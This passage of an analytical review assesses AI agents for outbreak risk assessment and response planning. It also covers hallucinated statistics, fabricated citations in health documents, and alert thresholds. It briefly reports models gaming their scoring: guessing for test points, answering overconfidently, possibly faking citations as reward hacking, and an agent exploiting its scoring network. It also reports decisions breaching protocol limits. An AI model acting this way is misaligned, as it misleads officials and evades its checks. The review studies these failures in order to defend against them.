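Wattamwar and Akwafuo conclude that ARIES is faster than manual work and better at checking sources against each other, but they report no timings and no comparison with a human analyst. They also conclude that a team of specialised agents can outperform a generic model, but all four set-ups were versions of ARIES. Given these gaps, the paper is best read as a description of a design.

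### From a report to a risk card

BioWatch Brief, a tool that Fickert, Anderson and Nai built at a hackathon in April 2026, also proposes a risk level. *BioWatch Brief* (Fickert, Anderson and Nai, 2026) describes the tool and includes a complete example of its input and output.

The example is an invented report from Kerala, India. Four health workers at one hospital have suspected encephalitis, and initial tests suggest Nipah virus, which fruit bats carry. Three of the four had contact with a patient who died after similar symptoms. That patient had reportedly eaten fruit from trees that bats visit. The state health ministry has begun its outbreak response and notified WHO.

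In the extraction stage, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini turns the report into a form with fixed fields, including pathogen, location, transmission routes and keywords. Ordinary code checks that the form is valid.

The retrieval code scores 21 entries, 16 past outbreaks and five policy documents, by the keywords they share with the form, without using a language model. It ranks outbreaks and policies separately so that neither kind can take the other's places, and keeps up to three outbreaks and two policies. For the Kerala report, it found the state's 2018 Nipah outbreak, with a score of 7. It found no policy document and returned a placeholder instead.

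In the last stage, GPT-4.1-mini receives the form and the retrieved entries and writes a risk card. The card puts the risk at level 4, "high", and gives five reasons and five next steps, such as contact tracing and confirmatory tests. It also lists three uncertainties, including the lack of laboratory confirmation of the virus so far.

Most of this is sensible advice. But the card changes some of the facts in the report.

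| In the report | On the card |
|---|---|
| Three of the four workers had contact with the patient who died | The cluster is "linked to a deceased patient" |
| The patient had reportedly eaten fruit from trees that bats visit | "Zoonotic exposure identified via contact with fruit bats" |
| No patient is known to have travelled outside the district | "No cases reported outside the district" |

The first change matters most. The fourth worker may have caught the virus from a colleague or from another, unrecognised patient. An investigator would want to know which, since such a patient could still be infecting people. The card doesn't include this question, even in its list of uncertainties.

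Fickert and colleagues saw no invented past outbreaks or web addresses in their tests, which they attribute to separating retrieval from writing. This is plausible, but the separation doesn't prevent errors in the facts of the new report, which the model still rewrites in its own words. Another weakness is that the policy search returned no results, and they acknowledge that keyword matching can miss relevant entries that use different terms.

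The researchers tested the tool on obvious high-risk outbreaks, ambiguous early reports, low-risk findings and one case unlike anything in the collection. For the last case, it correctly returned no comparison and flagged the gap. It also tended to flag uncertainty in cases the researchers found ambiguous. Every run produced correctly formatted output, but that does not show that the risk levels were correct.

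The main problem is that Fickert and colleagues wrote the scenarios, decided the right answers and used the same scenarios while developing the tool, so they could have unintentionally tuned it to these cases. The Kerala scenario is also easy because the collection includes an outbreak of the same virus in the same state. They acknowledge these limits and present the results as evidence that the design works as intended, not that it is accurate enough for practitioners. They say the tool cuts the first stage of an assessment from hours to minutes, but give no timings.

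Fickert and colleagues' most useful finding is that, during development, the model left out low-confidence results and placeholders unless they explicitly told it to include them. Without the placeholder, the Kerala card would have had no policy section, and a reader couldn't have known that the software had searched for guidance and found none. They recommend enforcing such requirements with fixed formats and automatic checks instead of prompts. A simple fix in this case could be to have ordinary code copy the placeholder onto the card without passing it through the model.

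### Drafting response plans

EpiPlanAgent, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Center for Disease Control and Prevention, lists tasks for responding to an outbreak. It is the only one of these systems whose published test timed professionals at work. The system combines the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a database of response measures for eight diseases, which Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compiled from more than 40 official documents and internal guidelines.

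The model first picks the disease from a list, and the software retrieves every measure in the database for that disease. Each measure has a trigger, such as a confirmed case. The model breaks these triggers into separate conditions, checks which of them the report meets, and writes the task list, with a responsible office and a deadline for each task. The district CDC, for example, may have 24 hours to investigate a dengue case and trace where the patient has been over the previous 14 days. A user can then give feedback, and the model revises the list.

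Mao and colleagues recruited 25 professionals and wrote 16 scenarios, two for each disease. Three independent experts scored each plan for completeness, meaning what percentage of the measures required by national guidelines it included.

| | Completeness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual plan | 68.7% | 24.5 minutes |
| EpiPlanAgent, first version | 78.0% | 1.8 minutes |
| EpiPlanAgent, after feedback | 82.4% | 1.5 minutes |

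The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because the third version received simulated expert feedback and the manual plans did not. A gain of about nine percentage points in a fraction of the time is still a good result. Junior staff with the tool (81.7%) did nearly as well as senior staff with it (83.5%), so it may help most where experienced planners are scarce.

The completeness score favours the tool. The checklist comes from national guidelines, and the tool's database also includes national guidelines, while the professionals relied on memory and manual searches. The score also does not penalise unnecessary or impractical measures, so a plan that listed every measure in the database would score well even if a district had the staff for only half of them.

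The paper's results are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a time saving of 93.9%, which matches the table, but the conclusion gives 61.8%. Mao and colleagues describe randomly assigning participants to a manual group or an EpiPlanAgent group, but they also call the design "pre–post", and their results for EpiPlanAgent cover all 25 people. If everyone used both methods, practice on the first could have helped with the second. The time for the revised plan is shorter than for the first version, so it probably covers only the revision. The whole process would then take about 3.3 minutes, still far less than 24.5 minutes. Reportedly, 91.5% of participants rated the tool very or extremely helpful, but no whole number of people out of 25 gives that percentage.

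The limit to eight diseases matters more for emergencies. The printed prompt requires the model to choose a disease from the list, with no option to answer "none of these". The list includes neither Ebola nor encephalitis of unknown cause. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't adapt to new pathogens without existing guidelines, and they plan to add live searches. For now, the tool is most useful when the authority already knows how to respond and needs to act quickly.

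### Policy advice in simulated epidemics

Researchers usually test an agent's advice on controlling an epidemic in simulation, because they can't rerun a real epidemic with different policies. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigns a language-model agent to each US state. The agents exchange information about infections and planned measures, then decide how to manage travel into their states. A standard epidemic model, calibrated on COVID-19 data from April to December 2020, calculates how the epidemic develops.

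Their main policy keeps the total number of visitors from each state fixed over several weeks and changes only when they arrive. In the model, the number of infectious arrivals in a week is the number of travellers multiplied by the infectious share of the population they come from. Suppose 80,000 people will travel over eight weeks, and 0.5% of people in their home state are infectious in the first four weeks but only 0.1% in the last four. Spreading the trips evenly brings in 240 infectious people (200 and then 40). Moving half of the early trips to the later weeks brings in 160 (100 and then 60). The agent has to predict which weeks will be safer.

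In a test with five states, this policy reduced infections by 25.7% and deaths by 34.0% compared with what actually happened. It also did better than random timing and simple rules based on expert judgement. With 20 states, the simulation had about 2.6 million fewer infections and 25,000 fewer deaths. Shi and colleagues tried several language models, and the more capable ones gave more consistent results.

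These effects are surprisingly large for a policy that only changes the timing of trips between states, since the virus was already spreading within them. In the model, a policy can change travel or testing but not how people behave at home. People are often more careful when cases rise and less careful when they fall, which would offset some of the gain. Shi and colleagues also project the benefit 180 days ahead by repeating the average daily increase of the last two weeks, so the projection does not account for a new wave or vaccines.

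The simulation is more convincing when it reveals a problem with a policy. Under another simulated policy, each state halved travel from one high-risk state for two weeks. The travellers went elsewhere, and infections rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. A health authority could learn from this result even if it didn't trust the exact percentages.

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard epidemic model with a neural network that learns from data how an epidemic develops under different measures. A language model proposes measures using public-health protocols and calculations such as the current rate of spread. The network then predicts the outcome, and the system stores lessons from these trial runs for later decisions. The table shows the change in hospitalisations over eight weeks, compared with the policies in the original data.

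| Data | Best earlier method | Language model alone | Full EpiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 records, Omicron wave | −37.5% | −46.0% | −59.3% |
| Simulated COVID-19 | −13.9% | −17.1% | −22.0% |
| Simulated influenza | −20.9% | −25.6% | −33.0% |

The 59.3% reduction in the first row is still a prediction, even though it is based on real records. Memon and colleagues saw that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the network that scores it, so they reran the simulated COVID-19 policies in the separate simulator that had produced the data. The ranking stayed the same, and EpiWorld's reduction was slightly larger, at 25.5%. This is a good check, but they couldn't do it for the 59.3% reduction because that data came from a real epidemic, not a simulator.

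There is reason to doubt that figure. The network estimated that US states' actual policies led to 406 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, and that having no measures at all would have led to 1,544. This would mean that measures prevented almost three-quarters of hospitalisations during the Omicron wave, which seems too many given how few restrictions most states still had. If the network overestimates the effect of measures, it probably also overestimates the value of an agent that recommends them.

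Memon and colleagues found that applying lessons from the Omicron wave to a simulated first wave, in which nobody had immunity, made outcomes 12.1% worse, a serious problem for a tool meant for new outbreaks. On the real US data, 41% of the system's 2,640 decisions fell outside the limits set by the protocols. Most of these kept masks and testing in place while a wave declined, which does little harm, but Memon and colleagues classify about 2% of all decisions as unsafe and would refer them to a person.

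### Why a gain in simulation may not appear in the field

A simulator carries out every recommendation, and the result depends heavily on that. Suppose 1,000 people are infected, each infects 1.2 others on average, and an agent recommends a measure that would reduce this average by 25%, to 0.9. With full compliance, new infections fall to about 350 per round after ten rounds of transmission. If only half of the population complies and the reduction is 12.5%, the average is 1.05 and new infections grow to about 1,630 per round. Memon and colleagues list public fatigue and political and economic constraints among the things their system leaves out.

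The estimated effect of a measure may also be wrong. Governments tend to impose restrictions when cases are rising, which is also when people become more careful. A model trained on records from these periods can easily credit a school closure with an effect that was partly due to people choosing to stay at home, or the reverse. Predictions are least reliable for combinations of measures that no government has tried, and an agent may rank those combinations highest.

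The agents also start with better information than officials have. In both studies they receive the name of the disease and regular figures for every state. In Ituri, officials didn't know at first that they were dealing with Ebola. The language models' training data may also include information on how COVID-19 spread and which measures people later thought had worked, hindsight that the officials in the comparison didn't have.

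Simulation is still an inexpensive way to reject a bad policy. If an agent does poorly even when everyone follows its advice, there is little reason to try it on a real outbreak. A good result is a reason to run a live trial. Memon and colleagues agree, writing that their tests, which they call retrospective, "cannot substitute for evaluation in a live deployment".

### What the tests have measured

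The best evidence concerns speed and completeness on narrow tasks. EpiPlanAgent drafted task lists in minutes, and experts found more of the required measures in them than in manual plans. But Mao and colleagues did not measure how long a responsible official would need to check such a list before signing it. The JRC's figures for extraction are good enough to use in planning. An authority could let such software sort reports by country, but a person would need to check every case count.

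None of the tests of BioWatch Brief, ARIES, EpiPlanAgent, EpiWorld or the coordinated state agents measured the effect on decisions in a live emergency. To do so, researchers would have to compare teams with and without a tool during real events and record how soon each team acted, what it decided and what it missed. They would need many events, because a single success or failure could be luck. Teams that already use AI to draft situation reports could do some of the groundwork without a new trial by logging how long each check takes and which figures they correct.

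## False statistics in automated outbreak reports

When staff have to correct a figure in an AI-drafted situation report, the model may not be at fault. A hallucinated statistic is a number in a model's output that its sources do not support, whether the model invented it, altered it or attached it to the wrong thing. The number is still hallucinated if it happens to be correct, for example when a model has no death count for a district and correctly guesses six.

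Some wrong figures have causes other than hallucination. A model that copies the 80 deaths in WHO's first notice on the Bundibugyo outbreak has reported its source correctly, even if the 65 in WHO's risk assessment is closer to the truth. The 246 suspected cases of mid-May were long out of date by August, but a report can still cite them accurately by including the date. If the model drops the date and presents 246 as the current total, the figure is a hallucinated statistic, because no source gives that total for August. A model that divides six by 40 and gets 16% instead of 15% has made an arithmetic error. Its inputs are right, so readers can find the mistake by redoing the division.

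Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Intrinsic hallucinations are the main concern when a model writes from retrieved documents, and they are easier to find because the correct figure is in those documents.

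### How a number goes wrong

A model can copy a case count correctly and still give the wrong place, date, period or case definition for it.

| Error | Example from the invented encephalitis cluster |
|---|---|
| Invented number | The hospital doesn't report how many patients are in intensive care, and the draft gives nine |
| Wrong place or date | The hospital's 40 cases become the total for the whole province, or last week's count becomes today's |
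| Suspected cases counted as confirmed | The draft gives 40 laboratory-confirmed cases instead of 12 |
| Cumulative count read as new cases | The total rises from 40 to 46, and the draft reports 46 new cases instead of six |
| Duplicates added together | The draft adds the 12 confirmed cases to the 40, which already include them, and reports 52 |
| Real citation that doesn't support the figure | The draft cites a genuine WHO page on Japanese encephalitis for the number of deaths, but the page doesn't mention the cluster |

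Searching the hospital's report for each number in the automated report would catch the unsupported figure of nine patients in intensive care, but it would miss the mislabeling of 40 cases as "confirmed", because the number 40 appears in the hospital's report.

Mistaking a cumulative count for new cases may do the most harm. A rise in total cases from 40 to 46 in a week is slow growth. If a report gave 46 as the number of new cases, the outbreak would appear to have more than doubled, and an official could reasonably call an emergency meeting.

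### Case fatality in the invented cluster

The case fatality ratio is the number of deaths in a group of cases divided by the number of cases in that group. The cluster has two correct ratios and at least one plausible but incorrect one.

| Deaths | Cases | Ratio | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (all) | 40 (all) | 15% | Yes, for all reported cases |
| 5 (confirmed) | 12 (confirmed) | 42% | Yes, for confirmed cases |
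| 6 (all) | 12 (confirmed) | 50% | No, because one of the six patients who died was not a confirmed case |

The opposite mistake, dividing the five confirmed deaths by all 40 cases, gives 12.5%.

Even the correct ratios are poor estimates of how deadly the disease is, partly because some patients are still ill. Suppose six of the 40 patients have died, ten have recovered and 24 are still in hospital. The final ratio could be anywhere from 15%, if all 24 survive, to 75%, if they all die. An analyst could count only the 16 patients who have died or recovered, which gives 38%, but that is too high if deaths tend to happen sooner than recoveries.

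The delay between counting a case and counting a death matters most when an outbreak is growing fast. Suppose a disease kills 40% of patients, always two weeks after they enter the count, and the cumulative number of cases doubles every week. The deaths so far all come from cases counted at least two weeks ago, which are a quarter of today's total, so the ratio of deaths to cases is only 10%. When the outbreak stops growing, the ratio climbs to 40% although the disease hasn't changed. A model summarising the weekly reports could easily write that the disease was becoming deadlier while citing every figure correctly.

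Undetected mild cases make the ratio too high. If another 60 people had mild encephalitis that nobody reported, the true ratio would be six in 100, or 6%. Laboratories may also test the sickest patients first, which could explain why 42% of the confirmed patients died but only one of the other 28 did. Uncounted deaths, such as those at home or those wrongly attributed to malaria, make the ratio too low.

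The numbers are also small. A 95% confidence interval for five deaths in 12 cases runs from about 15% to 72%, and for six in 40 from about 6% to 30%. These intervals account only for chance and assume that the patients are a random sample of everyone infected, which hospital patients are not.

In the Bundibugyo outbreak, dividing WHO's mid-May deaths by its suspected cases gives 26% or 33%, depending on the death count used. Dividing the August deaths by the confirmed cases gives 47%. A draft that presented this as a trend could mislead readers, because the percentages use different case definitions and come from different stages of the outbreak. Early in an outbreak, it is usually better to leave out the percentage and report the counts with their date, the case definition and the number of patients still ill.

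### Why models invent and misread numbers

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns which text is probable from a very large collection. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of recognising one. Take a mix of half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

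error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at that threshold. Both subtracted terms are usually small, because invalid statements far outnumber valid ones and pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. A model that can't identify the right answer will therefore often generate a wrong one.

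Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest to recognize. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of encephalitis cases in a province on a given day also follows no pattern, and for a new outbreak it isn't in the training data at all. The model has to get the number from a document or respond that it doesn't have it.

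The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

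Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may add to the problem by teaching models to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". The two results are compatible, but the second is more useful to a health authority, which can accept a system that leaves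 some questions unanswered.

It is less clear how much of the problem comes from models being unable to find the answer and how much from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. Its own experiment compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response is different. The distinction matters in practice because better documents help a model that lacks a fact but do much less for one that has learned to always give an answer.

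The statistical theory explains invented numbers better than misread ones. Kalai and colleagues exclude questions whose meaning depends on context that the model doesn't have, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. "How many cases are there?" is often such a question, as it was in the encephalitis cluster.

Other misreadings happen because the model is weak. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "two" or "three" in each of ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem step by step, counts letters reliably. Better models should therefore make fewer mistakes with a clear table, but they can't tell what a column headed "cases" means when the hospital hasn't explained what it counted.

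### How often it happens

Several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that retrieval reduces hallucination. How often a model with retrieval still gets a number wrong depends on the documents and the question, so an error rate measured on legal questions, for example, is a poor guide to outbreak reports. Consoli and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which older models extracted case counts from WHO notices and got about one in five wrong.

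Even a low error rate adds up in a long document. If each figure has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a situation report with 30 figures has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. At 5% per figure, the chance is 79%.

An authority can measure the error rate in its own reports by checking a random sample of figures against their sources, but it needs a fairly large sample. If staff check 100 figures and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 60% of reports with 30 figures would contain at least one error.

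### Non-existent sources in official health documents

The best-documented failures in official health documents involve citations in policy documents, not outbreak reports. The US "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025, on chronic illness in children, cites more than 500 studies and other sources. According to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, seven of them don't appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, told the news site she had not written it.

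One of the missing papers was cited for the claim that doctors overprescribe medicine in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. Its supposed first author, Harold Farber, denied writing it. He had done similar research, but it used data from 2011 to 2015 on a single Medicaid programme in Texas, so it can't support a claim about the whole country in 2025.

Some of the real citations were wrong too. The report cited a paper for an 800% increase in antipsychotic prescriptions for children between 1993 and 2009, but NOTUS found that the paper gives an eight-fold increase between 1995 and 2005. (If eight-fold means eight times the original number, the increase is 700%, not 800%.) A passage on children's sleep cited a study of college students. Checking that each paper exists would miss both errors.

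There is strong evidence that someone used AI on the report, but officials have not confirmed it. Law360 reported that some references contained "oaicite", a marker of OpenAI's tools. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, said that the report resembled known cases of AI use but that nobody could be certain. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) blamed minor citation and formatting errors and removed the seven references.

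Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, found that the updated MAHA report had new sources that backed its findings, and that some of the findings had been reworded. Correcting the references was necessary, but finding a source for a conclusion after publishing it is a weak way to establish a fact.

The consulting firm Deloitte has confirmed using AI on the Health Human Resources Plan it wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The 526-page plan, dated May 2025, cost nearly $1.6 million and was meant to guide ten years of hiring. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that do not exist or do not appear to exist. Two of these papers were cited for the claims that incentives to stay cost less than recruiting and training new staff, and that local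 recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of the first paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports Deloitte's statement that its staff had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations but had not used it to write the plan. The firm did not say that these were the false citations, although that is the obvious explanation. Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reports that the firm admitted that citations were wrong but stood by the plan. That position is hard to accept for the two claims about cost, because readers no longer have evidence for them, though they may be true.

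In June 2026, HHS published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices promote "body literacy", an approach based on teaching teenagers how a healthy body works. In a preliminary ruling on 19 August in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that some of the studies cited for this approach appear not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The use of AI in the notices is only suspected. In a declaration supporting the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor stated that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be entirely invented, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals.

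News coverage made the citations sound more decisive than they were. The headline of Vohnoutka (2026) is "Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources". The judge temporarily blocked the new policy, but the citations take up only a few lines of a 61-page opinion that relies mainly on vague requirements, contrary evidence and unexplained changes. The judge also declined to reinstate the grants HHS had already cancelled. A model that retrieved only the headline could overstate the role of the citations and wrongly report that the cancelled grants were restored.

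| Document | AI use |
|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, 2025 | Suspected, with "oaicite" markers as evidence |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan, 2025 | Confirmed by Deloitte for a small number of citations |
| HHS grant notices, 2026 | Suspected, from the pattern of errors |

Reporters and opponents in court found these errors, and they could start by searching for a title. A wrong case count is harder for outsiders to detect, because they need the hospital's or laboratory's data. The known cases may therefore be misleading about which errors are most common.

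### What each defence misses

Retrieval gives the model the day's figures but doesn't guarantee that the model will use them correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that training on the usual tests still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds nothing useful. A search can also return last week's bulletin, or a news article whose writer confused suspected and confirmed cases.

Scientific papers are not always reliable sources either. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林 (2026) interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. His team checked more than 125 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 by early 2026. At the time of the check, 98.4% of the affected papers had neither a correction nor a retraction. Topaz stresses that the study measured the increase but did not establish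 its cause, though the increase is consistent with the spread of language models.

Most papers have no fabricated references. Case counts come from bulletins, not journals, so fabricated references are more likely to affect background facts, such as how deadly a disease usually is. Review articles, an obvious place to look for these facts, had more fabricated references than other papers (16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6). While Topaz was polishing a commentary, an AI tool added a false reference to it, and several rounds of checking missed the reference before a journal editor questioned it.

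Officials can check figures faster when each one links to its source. A useful link leads to the exact sentence or table cell and records the figure's provenance, meaning the document's date, the case definition and any calculation. An official can see where the data came from in the dataset citations of WHO's PDX assistant, but may not be able to tell whether the assistant read the right row.

Software that tests whether links work would have caught the false paper attributed to Keyes, because its link was dead. But one citation in the Newfoundland and Labrador plan, to a supposed paper on respiratory therapists' workload during the pandemic, had a working link to a real article in the right journal on a different subject. Catching that kind of error requires a person or program to compare the claim with the linked text.

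Ordinary code can do the calculations. If the model passes six deaths and 40 cases to a small program, the program returns 15% every time. This prevents arithmetic errors, but if the model passes six deaths and 12 cases from a different group, the program returns a false 50%. A better program would take the name of a group, such as "laboratory-confirmed", instead of numbers, and fetch both the deaths and the cases for that group from a table. It could then return 50% only if the table were wrong.

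Automatic cross-checks can find some errors in the table. Confirmed cases can't exceed total cases, deaths can't exceed cases in the same group, and the rows have to add up to the total. In the cluster, the 12 confirmed and 28 unconfirmed cases add up to 40, and their deaths, five and one, add up to six. A draft with 40 confirmed and 28 unconfirmed cases would fail because they add up to 68. But a rule that only compares deaths with cases would miss the error if a draft assigned all six deaths to the 12 confirmed cases. Some rules also raise false alarms. A cumulative count normally shouldn't fall, but it can when laboratories rule out suspected cases.

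Comparing sources helps catch false statistics only if the sources are independent, since ten news articles may all repeat one mistaken bulletin. When WHO's notice gave 80 deaths and its risk assessment gave 65, software could have flagged the difference, but no rule could have determined which figure was right.

Software that asks a model the same question several times and looks for disagreement has a similar problem. It would have exposed the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but not a model that misreads an ambiguous column the same way every time. A vote among similar models, as in the Joint Research Centre's extraction program, has the same weakness.

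Another option is to have a second model check the first one's draft. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that using one language model to grade another strengthens the reward for confident answers, so the checker may miss a fluent mistake. It may also raise false alarms, which Topaz told 林 were the hardest technical problem in the team's study. Suppose 10 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would flag nine errors and about 50 correct figures, so only about 15% of its warnings would be real, which could cause alert fatigue.

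The last defence is to give no figure when the data are missing. The birthday test showed that asking the model to do this in the prompt is not enough. If a field is empty, code can enforce the rule by printing "not reported", much like the placeholder in BioWatch Brief. Code can't enforce it when the field contains a plausible guess, so the model also has to judge how sure it is.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, Kalai and colleagues reprint a plot showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A health authority therefore can't assume that a model's answers are right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence.

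Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. Test instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A correct answer would gain one point, "I don't know" would gain nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence, or nine points at 90%. A model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3), and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. They want developers to adopt this scoring in the main tests. A health authority can't control those tests, but it could use the same scoring to choose between products, with a penalty that reflects how much harm a wrong figure would do.

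The threshold for reporting a figure shouldn't be too strict. Almost every figure is uncertain early in an outbreak, and a system that withholds them all is useless. "Twelve confirmed cases as of Tuesday, 28 awaiting results" is accurate and far more helpful than a blank. When the system does withhold a figure, it should state what information is missing so that staff can ask the hospital for it.

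These defences work best together. The database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe suggest a simple design for situation reports. The model writes the sentences, and code inserts every number from a dated table. The model then can't alter a figure, though it can still describe it wrongly, for instance by calling six new cases a surge. Most of the remaining risk is that wrong figures are entered in the table. For a single cluster, staff can type in the 12, the 40 and the deaths in a minute or two. They can't do that for every news report from two dozen countries, so an authority might reserve manual entry for the figures that determine the risk level and accept some extraction errors in the rest.

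## From evidence to a risk level

Suppose staff have checked every figure on the encephalitis cluster by hand, and a model drafts the assessment. The neighbouring district has reported no cases, so the draft concludes that the outbreak is limited to one district and rates the risk as low. The figures are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The neighbouring district has no laboratory that can test for encephalitis viruses, so its lack of reports is very weak evidence that it has no cases.

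A risk level depends on four things, each of which needs a different test: the facts, what the assessor infers from them, how likely the assessor thinks each outcome is, and which mistake the authority most wants to avoid.

| Part | Question in the encephalitis example | How to test a model on it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Have laboratories confirmed 12 cases? | Compare the draft with the hospital's records |
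| Inference | Does the lack of reports next door mean there are no cases there? | Change one fact and see whether the conclusion changes as it should |
| Calibration | When the model puts the chance of spread at 30%, does spread follow about 30% of the time? | Compare many forecasts with what happened |
| Values | How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one outbreak? | Check whether the model follows the authority's own policy |

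The risk level often has no agreed right answer, since two competent teams can rate the same event differently. Comparing a model with one team measures only its agreement with that team. It is better to have several teams rate the event separately. If they split between moderate and high, either rating from the model is reasonable and a rating of "low" needs an explanation, although all the teams could still be wrong.

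Testers can check a model without knowing the correct risk level by changing the evidence and seeing how its estimate changes. Adding 50 negative test results from the neighbouring district should lower the estimated risk of spread, while reordering the report's paragraphs or translating it into French should have no effect. A model that fails either check is unreliable.

Testers can also replace the risk level, which can't turn out true or false, with predictions that can, such as "another district will confirm a case within 14 days." But a forecast may change the outcome. If officials vaccinate people in the district because of a warning and no case appears, the warning may still have been right, so testers also need to record how officials responded.

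No test can show that a model has the right values. The authority has to decide how much a missed outbreak matters compared with a false alarm, and then check that the model applies that decision.

### False alarms when real threats are rare

A system that scans news and rumours has to find a few real threats among thousands of signals. Its sensitivity is the share of real threats it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless signals it ignores. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 signals (1 in 200) are real threats, the other 9,950 are harmless, and the system has a sensitivity of 95%.

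| Specificity | Real threats flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 48 | About 498 | 9% |
| 99% | About 48 | About 100 | 32% |

A vendor could truthfully call the system in the first row 95% accurate, and an analyst could easily take this to mean that 95% of its alerts are real. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because a system that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% of the signals correctly and miss all 50 threats.

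Raising specificity from 95% to 99% saves the staff a lot of work. If each check takes an hour, one person would need almost 14 working weeks to check the alerts in the first row and less than four to check those in the second.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on where in the process the system works. If staff first discard obvious noise, so that 1 in 20 of the remaining signals is real, half of the alerts from the 95% system will be real. In practice the system may do worse at this stage, because the remaining signals are harder to tell apart. An authority therefore needs to know how common real threats were in a vendor's test data, because almost any system looks good on a test set in which half the reports describe real outbreaks.

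### How the cost of each error sets the threshold

Whether to act on an alert that is probably false depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the extra harm from failing to act on a real threat. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an outbreak is 99 times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call to a hospital, officials should call whenever the probability of an outbreak is above 1%. An alert with a 9% chance of being real therefore justifies a call. But if closing a market unnecessarily is half as bad as missing an outbreak, the threshold for closing it is 33%, and the same alert doesn't justify that. A system needs a separate threshold for each action, and a single risk level can't replace them.

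Which system is better also depends on how harmful a missed threat is compared with a false alert. Suppose a rival product has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Out of the same 10,000 signals, it misses 10 threats and raises about 100 false alerts, while the original system misses two or three and raises 498. The rival is more accurate overall because it makes far fewer errors in total. But the original is the better choice for any authority that would accept more than about 53 false alerts to avoid one missed threat.

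If the authority never discusses this choice, the developer makes it by setting a default threshold. The harm from a false alarm also depends on workload, because when staff are already behind, each unnecessary check delays a necessary one.

### Calibration

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a model reports 2% for signals that are real only 0.5% of the time, a team with a 1% threshold will check all of them even though their true probability is below the threshold.

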